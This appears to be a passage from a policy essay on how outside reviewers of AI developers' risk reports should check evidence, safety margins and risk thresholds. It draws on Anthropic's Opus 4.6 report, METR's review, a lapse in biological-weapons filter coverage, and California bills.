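Findings about evidence are also easier for others to check. Anyone who reads the survey question can see that "<50%" is not the same as "very low", whatever they think of Anthropic or AI. METR could also publish that criticism while agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion. If METR had been asked only whether Anthropic should keep selling Opus 4.6, it would presumably have said yes, and the survey's weakness might never have become public.

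But a developer can pick a threshold that its model is sure to pass. In the example, a developer with a result of 14.6% could raise its threshold to 15%, and evidence reviewers who had checked every transcript would have to report that the model was below it. Their report might make the new threshold look respectable. People who would limit reviewers to the evidence can answer that anyone may criticise a published threshold and that legislators should choose it. That answer is convincing only where legislators have set thresholds, and California's SB 53 leaves that to the companies.

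An evidence review can also miss what a developer leaves out of the evidence it submits. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its February risk report. It later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, but even a careful reader would have caught the gap only by asking whether the filters covered all of the company's traffic.

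Compliance reviews could help with this if auditors looked beyond procedure. Barrett and colleagues argue that testing a model is never enough without checks on the organisation that runs it, and point to aviation and nuclear power, where testing the product isn't enough either. No test of Claude would have revealed that someone had switched off a filter. An auditor or embedded evaluator who checked where the filters were running might have found out within days, but the auditors who carry out Anthropic's yearly procedural review may never check this.

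### Letting them check the margin

Margin reviewers can catch a developer whose allowances don't match its own aims. In Anthropic's survey, for example, employees answered a question about the next three months, but the company's next risk report came out six months after the February one. The software around Opus 4.6 could keep improving after those three months. A margin reviewer could have asked what covered the remaining time without judging how much risk is tolerable.

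No leading developer has stated its level of protection as a probability. Reviewers may therefore fill the gap themselves, as Google DeepMind's reviewers did with "severe harm", and end up reviewing the threshold without being asked to.

When a developer has not stated a goal, reviewers can report that and work out the result for several possible goals, as the additive panel did, instead of choosing one themselves. They can also check some things without a goal, such as whether the developer used the same allowances for its last model, or whether it counted a safeguard that has since failed. If every review complains about the missing goal, the developer may eventually find it easier to state one.

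Nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a final figure of one in 1,000, but a weaker reason to ignore a missing factor of 1.5, which comes from the developer's own records and matters however many attackers there are.

### Letting them judge the threshold

Developers profit from lax thresholds and the public bears most of the harm, so someone other than the developer should be able to object to the threshold itself. At present, outside reviewers are among the few people who have seen enough of the evidence to judge it well. If they must keep quiet about a threshold they consider reckless, readers may take their silence for approval.

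Yet nobody elected the reviewers, and the developer often chooses them. This matters more when reviewers judge thresholds than when they judge only evidence. Other scientists can find the mistakes a lenient reviewer misses in a company's arithmetic, but a reviewer's high tolerance for risk is not a mistake they can correct. Payment makes the problem worse, since developers could take their business to the reviewer who tolerates the most risk, as they might have under SB 813. Registering auditors, as AB 1405 proposed, would not help, because a high tolerance for risk is not misconduct.

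Supporters of a wide remit can reply that AI executives have no public mandate either, and that a reviewer's published opinion doesn't bind anyone. They can also note that Anthropic already asks reviewers to weigh its interests against society's when they judge its redactions. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the public has to rely on a reviewer to judge redacted passages it can't read, while anyone can form a view on whether to accept a risk once the company has published an honest estimate of it.

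Reviewers' lack of a mandate is therefore a strong argument against letting them *set* a threshold, but a much weaker one against letting them comment on it. A reviewer could add a personal view under a separate heading, as in the last item of the rewritten ozone advice, and say who paid for the review. Comparing companies would be even more useful. METR has seen non-public evidence from four developers, and if one of them accepted ten times as much risk as another, METR might be the only outsider who could notice. It could report the difference without saying which company was right, if both companies let it publish the figures.
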